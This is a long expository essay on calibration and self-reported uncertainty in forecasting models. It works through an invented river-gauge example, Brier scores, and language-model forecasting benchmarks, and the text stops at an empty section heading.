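# Does a forecasting model that reports its own uncertainty know what it doesn't know?

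## What a forecasting model can report about its own forecast

A forecasting model uses data about the past and present to predict something that nobody has yet observed, such as tomorrow's rain or next month's hospital admissions. Many models also report how uncertain the forecast is, as a number, a range or a phrase, and some add a note on the condition of the data behind it. People readily say that such a model knows what it doesn't know. Is that true, and in what sense?

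The description combines three claims. The first is that the model's probabilities match frequencies, which forecasters call calibration. For example, rain falls on about 70% of the days when the model gives a 70% chance of rain. The second is that the model's uncertainty rises when its data are poor, so a broken sensor or a late report leads to a wider range or a more cautious probability. The third and most ambitious is that the model knows something about itself, meaning roughly that it has some grasp of its own state of information as well as of the weather.

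These claims call for different evidence. A long list of forecasts and outcomes can show whether probabilities match frequencies. Testing whether uncertainty follows data quality requires comparing cases with good data to cases with bad data, and an overall record combines the two. It is much less clear what would count as evidence of self-knowledge, and philosophers disagree about it even for people.

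Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, write that "a well-calibrated forecaster must know what it knows". They explain this as meaning that outcomes given 70% confidence should happen roughly 70% of the time, which is only the definition of calibration. The phrase does little harm as shorthand in their paper, which goes on to measure calibration with ordinary statistics, but taken literally it claims much more than a match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

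In practice, too, one of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose a programmer adds one line to a forecasting program that doubles the width of every range whenever a sensor drops out. The program's uncertainty now rises when its data are poor. But the doubled ranges may still contain the truth much more or much less often than they should, and few people would say the extra line gives the program a view of itself.

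### The forms of report

Three kinds of forecasting system matter most here, and each produces its statement of uncertainty differently. A statistical model estimates from past data how outcomes depend on inputs, then uses the fitted equations to calculate a distribution of possible outcomes for the new case. A weather ensemble simulates the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread of the results serves as the measure of uncertainty. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, generates its forecast as text, and when prompted for a probability or degree of confidence, it generates that as text too.

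The simplest report is a single probability, such as a 30% chance of flooding. For a quantity, such as the height of a river, a model usually reports an interval with a probability attached, such as a 90% probability that the river will crest between 3 and 5 metres. Without that probability, nobody can check the interval, because they don't know how often the river should crest outside it.

An ensemble gives a set of simulated outcomes, called members. According to the UK Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*, a typical ensemble has 20 to 50 members, and the forecast is more certain when they stay close together. The raw probability of an event is the share of members in which it happens, so if a river floods in 15 of 50 members, the raw chance of a flood is 30%. River forecasters also use ensembles, and NOAA (2025), the US weather and ocean agency, recommends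 ensemble forecasts of streamflow for decisions about flood risk.

The scatter reflects whatever the designers chose to vary. *Capturing uncertainty in forecasts based on AI*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes ensembles that vary the forecast model slightly as well as the starting conditions, since either may be wrong. The method doesn't depend on physical simulation. The Royal Meteorological Institute of Belgium's *New probabilistic model of the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System* covers a machine-learned ensemble that ECMWF released in July 2025. In both kinds of ensemble, if every run starts from the same faulty reading with only small perturbations, the runs can agree closely and all be wrong, however many are counted.

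A second-order forecast gives a spread of possible probabilities instead of one probability. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) produce such spreads for questions about future events using the Beta distribution, a two-parameter family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, so they give the event the same 60% chance. But the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points for Beta(30, 20) and 20 points for Beta(3, 2), so Beta(3, 2) is much vaguer about where the true probability lies.

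The spread that Dai and colleagues obtain for a language model's forecast may be very useful, but it is hardly that model's account of itself, because a second, much smaller model produces it. They give the second model the question and the first model's probability, having trained it on outcomes and on human forecasts from the platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. They point out that it has no access to the first model's internal confidence. It learns how wide to make the spread from how far human forecasts differed or market prices moved.

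Verbal confidence is confidence that a system writes out in a sentence, using either words ("likely", "fairly sure") or numbers. It is ambiguous because it can refer to the event or to the estimated probability of the event. "No flood, 70% confident" is a statement about the river, equivalent to a 30% chance of flooding. "The chance of a flood is 30%, and I am fairly confident of that figure" adds a statement about the 30% estimate itself. A language model asked simply for its confidence can give either kind of answer.

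In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a language model writes out its reasoning, then an answer, then the probability that the answer is correct, so the stated probability depends on the question and on everything the model has already written. The model also has internal probabilities for each possible next piece of text. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats these and the written number as separate measurements and doesn't assume that they agree. A model that writes "70%" need not have assigned a probability of 0.7 to anything. Sarfati and colleagues train small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from the model's internal activity whether a forecast is correct, but this estimate is the researchers' measurement rather than something the model reports.

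*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) recounts a finding by Xiong and colleagues that the confidence figures models write mostly fall between 80% and 100% and are mostly multiples of 5. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) concludes that language models rank probability words much as people do but are calibrated differently, and that neither using a larger model nor asking for an explanation reliably corrects the resulting inflation.

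*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that when a language model is asked how confident it is, "the answer is more text", produced by a system that has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right. The model's stated confidence is text, but it could still be informative, just as a thermometer reading is only the height of a column of liquid and still tracks temperature. Experiments are needed to determine whether the stated confidence tracks anything.

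The last form is the data-quality report, which describes the inputs as complete, missing, noisy, stale or in conflict. One system in epidemiology produces several forms of report at once. *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)*, a page from the US public health agency CDC, covers Rt, the average number of new infections that each infectious person causes. Infections are growing when Rt is above 1. The agency's statistical model estimates a distribution of possible Rt values from emergency department visits, and the share of the distribution above 1 is the probability of growth. The page translates that probability into labels that, unlike a language model's "likely", have fixed numerical meanings. More than 90% is "Growing", 75% to 90% is "Likely Growing", 25% to 75% is "Not Changing", and two more labels cover decline in the same way.

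Converting a distribution into a word loses some information. "Not Changing" covers both a narrow distribution centred on 1, which is good evidence that the epidemic is flat, and a wide one with the same centre, which means that the epidemic could be growing or shrinking fast.

CDC publishes "Not Estimated" instead of a trend for places where more than 20% of the dates in the past eight weeks had no reported visits for the disease, where the reported numbers show recent sustained anomalies, or where the model fails reliability checks. According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, automated scans look for anomalies in the total number of visits each jurisdiction reports, and reviewers examine estimates that look unstable or have unusually large uncertainty, which should catch the widest distributions. So the reporting on data quality comes largely from the agency's procedures and people rather than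 from the statistical model.

Even a plain report of this kind can be unclear about what it describes. One CDC page gives insufficient data as the reason for the 20% rule, and another gives insufficient disease circulation. These explain a run of days without visits differently, and only the first is a problem with the data.

Google attaches a quality label to its flood forecasts. *Access Flood Virtual Gauges* calls a location "verified" if Google could test its river model there against past streamflow or satellite images and the model scored well. It calls a location "virtual" if Google lacked the data for a test or the model didn't score well enough. In most cases the same model runs at both kinds of location. The label therefore describes the model's past performance at a location and doesn't show whether today's inputs arrived. "Virtual" also covers both untested forecasts and forecasts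 with a known weakness, which users might want to tell apart.

### Four forecasters and a gauge that fails

River gauges fail, often when their readings are most needed. During the Texas floods of 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River at Hunt rose 22 feet in two hours. The gauge there recorded 29½ feet before the water covered it and it stopped working, according to a National Weather Service meteorologist cited in The Texas Tribune's *In Texas region prone to catastrophic floods, questions grow* (2025). The US Geological Survey wrote that day in *Heavy Rainfall Overnight* (2025) that Hunt was its only gauge not reporting and that the site was inaccessible.

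Readings can also be lost when the gauge is working. In July 2026, with Texas flooding again, the GOES-19 satellite went out of service and real-time gauge data stopped. USGS's *Heavy Rainfall & Continued Flooding in Texas* (2026) reported on 17 July that the data had returned the previous afternoon, and also listed three gauges under water. NOAA (2026) reported that the outage, counted across all the satellite's products, lasted 2 days, 2 hours and 23 minutes.

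An invented example can show how a failed gauge affects a forecast. Over 1,000 days, a river floods on 300, or 30%. Each morning, an upstream gauge sends the forecasting system a signal of "danger" or "no danger". The gauge works on 800 days. On the other 200 it has failed, and the system keeps receiving a signal from before the failure.

| Gauge | Signal | Days | Floods | Share of days with a flood |
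|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Danger | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Working | No danger | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Failed | Danger (stale) | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Failed | No danger (stale) | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| All days | | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The signal is very informative while the gauge works. Once the gauge has failed, floods follow on 30% of days whatever the signal, so the signal is useless for forecasting. The signal also can't reveal the failure, because it reads "danger" on a quarter of days in either condition. To learn that the gauge has failed, a forecaster needs another source, such as a status flag from the equipment.

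In the invented record, floods are equally common on days when the gauge fails and days when it works, so a failure is no evidence about the river. At Hunt, on the Guadalupe, the flood destroyed the reading, and a sensible forecaster would have treated the missing reading as a bad sign. The invented record leaves this out so that a failure only removes information. It also treats the counts as exact long-run frequencies, so luck plays no part.

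Four forecasters each give a probability of flooding every morning. The *constant forecaster* ignores the gauge and always gives 30%, the long-run frequency of floods. The *gauge-blind model* gives 90% after a danger signal and 10% otherwise. Those figures are right when the gauge is working, but the model doesn't receive the gauge's status flag, so it gives the same figures when the gauge has failed.

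An engineer gets the *recalibrated gauge-blind model* by correcting the 90% and 10% forecasts against the whole record, without separating out the days when the gauge failed. Floods came on 195 of the 250 days with a danger signal, so 90% becomes 78%. They came on 105 of the other 750 days, so 10% becomes 14%. The *gauge-aware model* receives the status flag. It gives 90% or 10% when the gauge works and 30% when it has failed.

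| Kind of day | Constant | Gauge-blind | Recalibrated gauge-blind | Gauge-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working, danger | 30% | 90% | 78% | 90% |
| Working, no danger | 30% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| Failed, danger (stale) | 30% | 90% | 78% | 30% |
| Failed, no danger (stale) | 30% | 10% | 14% | 30% |

When the gauge fails, the constant forecaster and the gauge-aware model issue the same number. A resident who sees only "30%" can't tell whether the model never uses the gauge or normally uses it but has no reading that day. A data-quality report beside the forecast ("gauge not working; figure is the long-run average") would show the difference.

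The gauge-aware model could also have issued no forecast on those days. The rainfall method in *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) combines six hourly inputs and returns nothing if any is missing, rather than substituting an average. The paper acknowledges that this is adequate for checking past forecasts, where incomplete cases can be dropped, but not yet for daily operation, where one missing hour would withhold the whole six-hour forecast. Withholding a forecast makes the missing data obvious, but it also discards what the forecaster still knows, which is that floods come on three days in ten on this river.

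## Calibration, confidence, and why a good record does not prove knowledge

A single day can't show whether a 30% chance of flooding was right, since the river either floods or doesn't. Over many days there is something to check, namely whether the forecaster is calibrated. With Y equal to 1 on a day with a flood and 0 on any other day, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | forecast = p) = p

for every value of p that the forecaster uses. The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the frequency of floods among the days with forecast p. The same idea works for ranges. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), calls a forecaster's 75% intervals well calibrated if they contain the true value 75% of the time in the long run.

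Confidence is the number that the system attaches to its answer. The gauge-blind flood model gives either 90% or 10% every morning, so it is always 90% confident in the outcome it favours. That outcome happens on 84% of the 1,000 days, so the model is overconfident by 6 percentage points. The gauge-aware model has an average confidence of 86% and is right on 86% of days. The constant forecaster is 70% confident of no flood every day and is right on 70% of days. A calibrated forecaster can therefore have high or low confidence.

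Three of the four flood forecasters are calibrated over the whole record. The constant forecaster is calibrated because it always forecasts the overall frequency of floods, and the recalibrated gauge-blind model is calibrated because the engineer took its figures from the record. The gauge-aware model's three figures also match how often floods follow them. The raw gauge-blind model is not calibrated, because floods follow 78% of its 90% forecasts and 14% of its 10% forecasts.

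A forecaster can be calibrated without looking at any evidence about the day ahead. Dawid remarked in 1982 that someone who always quoted the long-run frequency of rain would be calibrated. Foster and Hart (2022) give a starker example in *Calibeating*, in which rain falls on every odd-numbered day and never on an even one. A forecaster who says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day. The second forecaster lacks resolution. Resolution measures how much the frequency of the event differs between occasions given different forecasts, so it is zero for anyone who always gives the same forecast.

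### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score measures calibration and resolution together. For one forecast, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the river floods and 0.81 if it doesn't. The score for a record is the average over all days, and lower is better.

Squaring may look arbitrary, but it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the true chance of a flood is q and the forecaster says p. The expected score is

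q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and the other term is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not strictly proper. On a river that floods on 30% of days, always forecasting 30% gives an average distance of 0.42, while always forecasting 0% gives 0.30, so a forecaster would score better by saying that floods never happen.

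The Brier score for a record also splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + base uncertainty.

The reliability term is the squared gap between each day's forecast and the flood frequency on all days with that forecast, averaged over days. It is zero for a calibrated forecaster, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the squared gap between that flood frequency and the overall frequency of 30%, also averaged over days. Base uncertainty is the score for forecasting the overall frequency every day, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and it depends only on the river.

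The gauge-blind model has a reliability gap of 12 points on a quarter of days and 4 points on the rest, so its mean squared gap is 0.0048. Its resolution is 0.0768 and the uncertainty term is 0.21, so its Brier score is 0.0048 − 0.0768 + 0.21 = 0.138.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Gauge-blind | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.138 |
| Recalibrated gauge-blind | 0 | 0.077 | 0.133 |
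| Gauge-aware | 0 | 0.096 | 0.114 |

The only miscalibrated forecaster of the four scores much better than the constant forecaster. Most people in the valley would prefer it, since a warning that somewhat overstates the danger is more useful than the same figure every morning.

Foster and Hart describe forecasting as sorting days into bins and then labelling each bin. The gauge-blind model sorts days by the gauge's signal and labels the bins 90% and 10%. The engineer who recalibrates it changes the labels to 78% and 14% but keeps the same sorting, which eliminates the reliability term and leaves the resolution unchanged. For Foster and Hart, expertise lies in the sorting. They also prove that relabelling doesn't need hindsight. Replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier days with the same forecast achieves, in the long run, the same improvement as correcting the finished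 record.

Because the labels are so easy to correct, Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of experts than calibration alone. They are right, but the score doesn't show where the expertise comes from. Suppose the gauge were somewhat better, so that floods followed 209 of the 250 danger signals and 91 of the other 750 signals. A model that forecast those two frequencies and never checked whether the gauge was working would also score 0.114, the same as the gauge-aware model. To learn which model responds to a broken gauge, we have to look separately at the days when it is broken, as we do later.

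### Expected calibration error

Many machine learning papers report calibration by itself, as the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group forecasts into bins by probability, find the absolute gap in each bin between the average forecast and the frequency of the event, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin. With separate bins for 10% and 90%, the gauge-blind model's ECE is a quarter of 12 percentage points plus three quarters of 4 percentage points, or 0.06.

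The calculated error depends heavily on how the researcher bins the forecasts. With a single bin, the error is zero because the gauge-blind model's average forecast and the frequency of floods are both 30%. The model's forecasts are too high after a danger signal and too low otherwise, and these errors cancel when averaged together.

Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because each holds so few forecasts that luck looks like miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 50% on ten occasions, the chance that the event happens on exactly five of them is only about one in four, and the observed frequency will differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average. So an ECE from a few hundred forecasts in ten bins will be above zero however good the forecaster is, and comparing two ECEs means little unless the bins and the number of forecasts are similar.

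### Where AI forecasters stand

The best-known comparison between AI systems and people is ForecastBench, a running set of questions about future events. The people are superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 post by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, gives the latest results. The top system, from Cassi AI, is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as are systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, which means that equally good forecasters would often differ by at least this much through chance. The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind lie between 0.14 and 0.16.

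ForecastBench takes its dataset questions from regular series of figures, such as share prices, and its market questions from forecasting platforms. The market questions more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system now ranks above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no model had done before.

The institute has good reason to include "likely" in its title. Superforecasters last answered questions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the questions AI systems face now. It says this estimate becomes less reliable with time. The confidence intervals also overlap a lot, and the institute reads the results as closer to parity than to an AI lead. It plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should provide better evidence than further extrapolation.

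Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* is more sceptical. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead. Its post uses standings from April 2026, when superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always guessing 50% earns 50. The July results have made that argument out of date, but other objections still stand. Developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them. The superforecasters of 2024 answered many questions under time pressure and without working in teams, though they tend to do best in teams. The questions are also all yes-or-no, while many clients want probabilities for several outcomes.

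Good Judgment also repeats a finding by the benchmark's own team that the language model GPT-4.5 gave almost the same forecasts as the market when the prompt included the market's forecasts. The correlation between the two was 0.994, and they matched exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A system that copies the market may have a good Brier score and be well calibrated, since prediction markets often are, but any knowledge its forecasts reflect belongs to the traders.

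Copying market prices doesn't explain every good score. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured how much market prices contributed to their system's accuracy on ForecastBench questions from prediction markets. A language model without search or the market price had a Brier score of 0.116. Giving it the price improved this to 0.103, still worse than the price alone at 0.096. With search but no price, the system scored 0.085, and with both it scored 0.075. The system was therefore finding something the price didn't reflect, at least on these 76 questions.

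These rankings don't measure calibration separately, because the leaderboard combines it with resolution in one score. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried to measure it directly. For the KalshiBench test in December 2025, Nel gave five language models 300 questions from the prediction exchange Kalshi. The questions were resolved after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode. Only Claude did better than a forecaster who always gave the base rate of 40%, and its Brier score was only about 6% lower. Developers have since replaced all five models, so these figures describe late 2025.

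The figures themselves are also a problem. Nel's prompt asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and then for its confidence "that the answer is 'yes'". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50% only once. Taken literally, it predicted at least 230 times that an event wouldn't happen while giving that event at least a 50% chance. Much more probably, it was giving its confidence in its own answer, so that "no, 90%" meant a 10% chance of the event.

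Nel's scoring seems to have taken such a number as a 90% chance of the event. In his table of results by confidence, GPT-5.2's "accuracy" averages 40%, which is the share of questions that resolved "yes", but the model's answers were right 65% of the time. If its numbers referred to its answers, its average confidence of 80% was about 15 points too high, which is far less overconfidence than 0.395 suggests. The same pattern is weaker in three of the other models and barely present in Claude. The benchmark's ranking may therefore depend a good deal on how each model interpreted the instruction, and it is weak evidence for Nel's claim that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

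This objection applies less to Claude's figures, which show overconfidence at high probabilities. Claude gave a probability of 90% or more on 20 questions, with an average of about 95%, and the event happened in 14 of them, or 70%.

Some other forecasting models are considerably better calibrated. Time-series foundation models learn from many unrelated series of numbers and can then continue a series they haven't seen, such as a patient's glucose readings. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on six datasets. These models forecast a whole distribution, so if they are well calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes should fall below the forecast's 10% point, a fifth below its 20% point, and so on. The average gap between the expected and actual shares was mostly near or below 5 percentage points, and the models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident.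 Two older methods did worse. On the dataset of patent counts, every method was badly calibrated.

Adler and colleagues repeat the familiar warning that a model could be calibrated by always predicting the overall distribution and ignoring its inputs, so they also measured the width of the models' intervals. Their paper gives an example of how measuring accuracy and calibration with a single score can mislead. On the glucose data, a popular score that rewards both ranks ARIMA, an older method, as the best calibrated, but a measure of calibration alone does not.

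### Calibration that somebody adds afterwards

Alur and colleagues built the AIA Forecaster at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several language-model agents search for news and each produce a probability. A supervising agent looks for disagreements among them, runs more searches and settles on one figure. A short formula then changes that figure before the system reports it.

The reason for the formula is that language models tend to hedge. Alur and colleagues found that their models often gave something like 60% where 85% would have been right. The correction they use, Platt scaling, works on the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In their version it multiplies the log odds by √3, or about 1.73:

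log(p′/(1 − p′)) = √3 × log(p/(1 − p)).

Scaling moves forecasts away from 50%, so 60% becomes 67%, 85% becomes 95%, and 40% becomes 33%, while a forecast of exactly 50% doesn't change. On one version of ForecastBench, this lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Alur and colleagues took the coefficient from earlier theoretical work rather than fitting it to the benchmark, so overfitting doesn't explain the gain. They caution that scaling helps only when the original forecast is on the correct side of 50%, because it also makes mistaken forecasts more extreme.

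The same formula would reduce the accuracy of a forecaster that didn't hedge. It would change the gauge-aware flood model's 90% forecasts to 98% and its 30% forecasts to 19%, worsening its Brier score from 0.114 to 0.121. Language models seem to vary in whether they need the correction. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though his preliminary results with Kimi K2.5 showed small gains.

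The AIA Forecaster's calibration could belong to the language model or to the pipeline around it. The difference doesn't matter to a user who reads only the final figure, but it matters to anyone who wants to credit the model with knowing its own limits. If a clock runs five minutes fast and its owner always subtracts five minutes, the owner gets the right time, but the clock is still fast. Similarly, the language model in the pipeline still outputs 60%, and the knowledge that it hedges is in a formula that people chose.

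The correction's location is a weak reason for caution, though, because the engineers could build the multiplication into the model's last stage without changing any output. Training also adjusts a model against outcomes, and nobody says that what a model gains in training isn't its own. A stronger reason is that the formula uses only the forecast. It turns 60% into 67% whether the search found ten good articles or none. In Foster and Hart's terms, it changes the labels and leaves the sorting alone, so it can't give the system any new information about the case.

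### Calibration without any knowledge of the process

The constant flood forecaster knows that the river floods on 30% of days, but a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing the frequency in advance. Dawid describes one who starts with no idea how often it rains and, after r rainy days out of n, gives a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) for the next day. If the frequency of rain settles to some value, the forecasts settle to the same value and are calibrated in the long run. This forecaster learns nothing about rain except its overall frequency, so it misses any tendency of rain to follow rain.

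But the frequency might never settle down. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra treat this worst case as a game against an opponent, Nature, who chooses the weather and may try to make the forecasts look bad. They show that a forecaster who knows nothing about how Nature chooses can still become calibrated on any sequence of weather, if allowed to randomise the forecasts.

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves that a forecaster who doesn't randomise cannot guarantee calibration. For any fixed rule that turns past weather into a forecast, the real chance of rain can depend on the forecast in such a way that the two are never equal. In Oakes's construction, the chance is 80% when the rule gives 30%, and 30% when the rule gives 70%. The forecaster therefore stays miscalibrated, however many forecasts they make.

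Randomising helps because Nature must choose the weather before the forecaster draws. Foster and Hart point out that some of the procedures are very simple. A forecaster can use only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and tally how often it has rained after each figure. Suppose rain has followed the 30% forecasts on 35% of days and the 40% forecasts on 36% of days, so 30% has been too low and 40% too high. The next morning the forecaster picks one of the two at random, favouring whichever has accumulated less error. Rain will improve the record if the pick was 40% and worsen it if the pick was 30%, and a dry day will do the reverse, so no weather is bad for both picks.

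Such a pair of neighbouring figures always exists, because a 0% forecast can't be too high and a 100% forecast can't be too low, so "too low" must change to "too high" somewhere between them. If a figure has a perfect tally or no tally yet, the forecaster uses that figure instead. A fine enough scale can make the remaining error as small as required.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of the work that followed, proves a slightly weaker version of the result by a different route. If Nature had to announce its strategy first, the forecaster could calculate the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest allowed figure and be almost perfectly calibrated. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that a forecaster who may randomise can do just as well when the order is reversed and Nature's strategy is unknown. This proves that a winning strategy exists but does not show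 how to construct one.

The amount of randomness can be very small. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) cites work by Kakade and Foster in which a forecaster only rounds an ordinary forecast up or down at random. But the randomness doesn't help if Nature sees the drawn number before choosing the weather. This type of calibration is also slow. In *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022), Gupta and Ramdas say that randomised methods reduce the error in proportion to 1/√T after T days, so halving it takes four times as long, and they prove that no method can do better in general.

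No one thinks weather services or language models run this procedure, but it shows that a forecaster can build a long calibrated record without understanding anything about the weather. It only has to keep tallies of its own forecasts and flip a weighted coin. This undermines the common argument that such a record would be very unlikely without some understanding. On the flood record, this forecaster's Brier score would end up near 0.21, like the constant forecaster's.

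### Harder tests

A forecaster can prepare for stricter tests than overall calibration if it knows them in advance. An examiner might check the forecasts separately on odd and even days, on days after rain, or on days after three dry ones. These checks expose a forecaster who always says 50% even though rain comes in a regular pattern. But Foster and Vohra's survey reports a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that, for any countable list of such checks, a randomising forecaster can pass all of them on every possible sequence. The list can include every check of this type that a computer program could carry out.

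In 2003 Sandroni extended the result to any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of days and almost always passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. For every such test, there is a randomised forecasting strategy that passes with the same high probability whatever the weather does. A one-day test, for example, can hardly fail anyone, because any forecast might be the true probability, and the test must almost always pass a forecaster who gives the true probability.

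The theorem assumes that the examiner knows nothing about the process and judges one forecaster in isolation. Foster and Vohra discuss several ways to relax these assumptions.

One way to test for knowledge is to compare forecasters. Al-Najjar and Weinstein devised a test that can tell which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, provided that one of them does. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if neither does, both can produce false forecasts that pass. Proper scores such as the Brier score are also good for ranking two forecasters, but an examiner who sees only a score of 0.114 can't tell whether it is close to the best possible without knowing how predictable the river is.

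Another way to tell informed forecasters from uninformed ones is to restrict the kinds of process they may face. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and two colleagues assume that the process is learnable and that a forecaster can eventually stop learning about it. They then ask the forecaster to name a date by which it will be able to predict long-run frequencies sharply. An informed forecaster passes this test, but an uninformed one can't guarantee that it will. The drawback is that the examiner must already know something about the process that doesn't come from the record.

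Limited computing power can also keep an ignorant forecaster from passing a test. Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that such a forecaster could pass only by solving a version of the problem of factoring large numbers, which most experts believe no program can solve efficiently. The theorem guarantees that a strategy for passing exists, but not that anyone could run it.

Dekel and Feinberg offer perhaps the most useful idea for testing forecasting software. Their test examines the forecasting rule itself, including the forecasts it would have given if events had gone differently. The mathematical version needs an unlimited record and some delicate assumptions about infinite sets. But a program differs from a human expert in that anyone with a copy can run it again on a changed history, using inputs that its record of past forecasts doesn't contain.

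### Being certain of one's own calibration

Dawid's theorem shows that an ideally consistent forecaster's opinion about its own calibration is no evidence that it is well calibrated.

The forecaster in the theorem is a coherent Bayesian, meaning that its probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody could offer it a set of bets that it considers fair but is certain to lose money on. Each day it learns what happened and updates its probabilities before forecasting the next day. Suppose we select days by any rule that decides whether to include each day before its outcome is known. Dawid proves that the forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim that, as the number of selected days grows, the gap between its average forecast and the frequency of the event on those days will shrink to zero. If we select the days with forecasts close to 30%, this is ordinary calibration, so the forecaster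 is certain that it will prove calibrated.

When the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, the error is +0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it doesn't. Weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities, these average to zero. Under those probabilities, nothing the forecaster has already seen can help predict the error, because the forecast already uses all of that information. So according to the forecaster's own probabilities, the errors are pure chance and must average out to zero over a long enough run.

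All of this holds under the forecaster's own probabilities, which can be unreasonable. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, mentions a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but will probably be proved wrong within a week. Similarly, if the gauge-blind flood model were a coherent Bayesian whose assumptions left no room for gauge failure, it would assign probability 1 to floods following 90% of its danger signals in the long run, even though floods have followed only 78% of them on record.

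A coherent forecaster would keep trusting its forecasts even when the evidence went against them. Dawid imagines a forecaster who gives a median for each day's highest temperature, a value that the temperature should exceed half the time. Over a long period, 80% of days are hotter than the median. To remain coherent, the forecaster must treat each result as a fair coin toss and attribute the whole run to extraordinary luck. It will still give the next day's temperature an even chance of exceeding the median.

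The forecaster's certainty is justified if the forecaster's assumptions allow for the process that really generates the weather and the data can pin that process down. Under fairly mild conditions, the forecasts will then become calibrated. But an outsider would want to know whether the assumptions do allow for that process, and the forecaster is equally certain either way.

Dawid took the result as a problem for the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and no sensible person would give their own miscalibration a probability of zero. Yet a coherent forecaster has to, and if it corrects its forecasts after a bad run, as the flood engineer did, it stops being coherent. Kadane was less worried. He found it reasonable to believe that in the infinitely distant future he would have learned everything about the next day's rain except for pure chance. He also pointed out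 that no finite run of bad results contradicts a claim about an infinite one. That defends the theorem, but it makes the forecaster's certainty even less useful as evidence, since nothing anyone could observe would count against it.

Dawid had left open whether a set of probabilities could be chosen to take account of past performance and so be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes proved in one page that no such set exists. Philosophers still disagree about whether it is rational for a forecaster to be certain of being calibrated, and *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* returns to Dawid's question.

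Dawid observed that the difficulty would be harmless for a statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users never thought it infallible. They use it while it seems to work and modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with what happens. He thought that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively. The people who record the program's results supply the doubt, so its own probabilities don't have to express it.

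## Uncertainty about the event and uncertainty about the probability

A forecaster has two coins. The first is fair, and the forecaster knows it. The second came from a machine that makes equal numbers of two kinds of coin that look the same. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The forecaster should give heads a 50% chance on the next toss of either coin. But the forecaster already knows everything useful about the fair coin, whereas a few tosses of the second coin would move its forecast close to 90% or 10%.

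Aleatoric uncertainty remains even if the forecaster knows the true probability, given the available inputs. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what that true probability is. If q is the true probability of heads and m is its average over the possibilities, the total uncertainty about the next toss splits exactly:

m(1 − m) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q.

The left side is 0.25 for both coins. For the fair coin, all of it is aleatoric. For the biased coin, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 is aleatoric, and the other 0.16 is epistemic, because q is always 0.4 from its average and 0.4² = 0.16. Many machine learning papers measure uncertainty by entropy instead of variance, which splits the biased coin's one bit of uncertainty into 0.47 bits aleatoric and 0.53 bits epistemic.

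### Where the line falls

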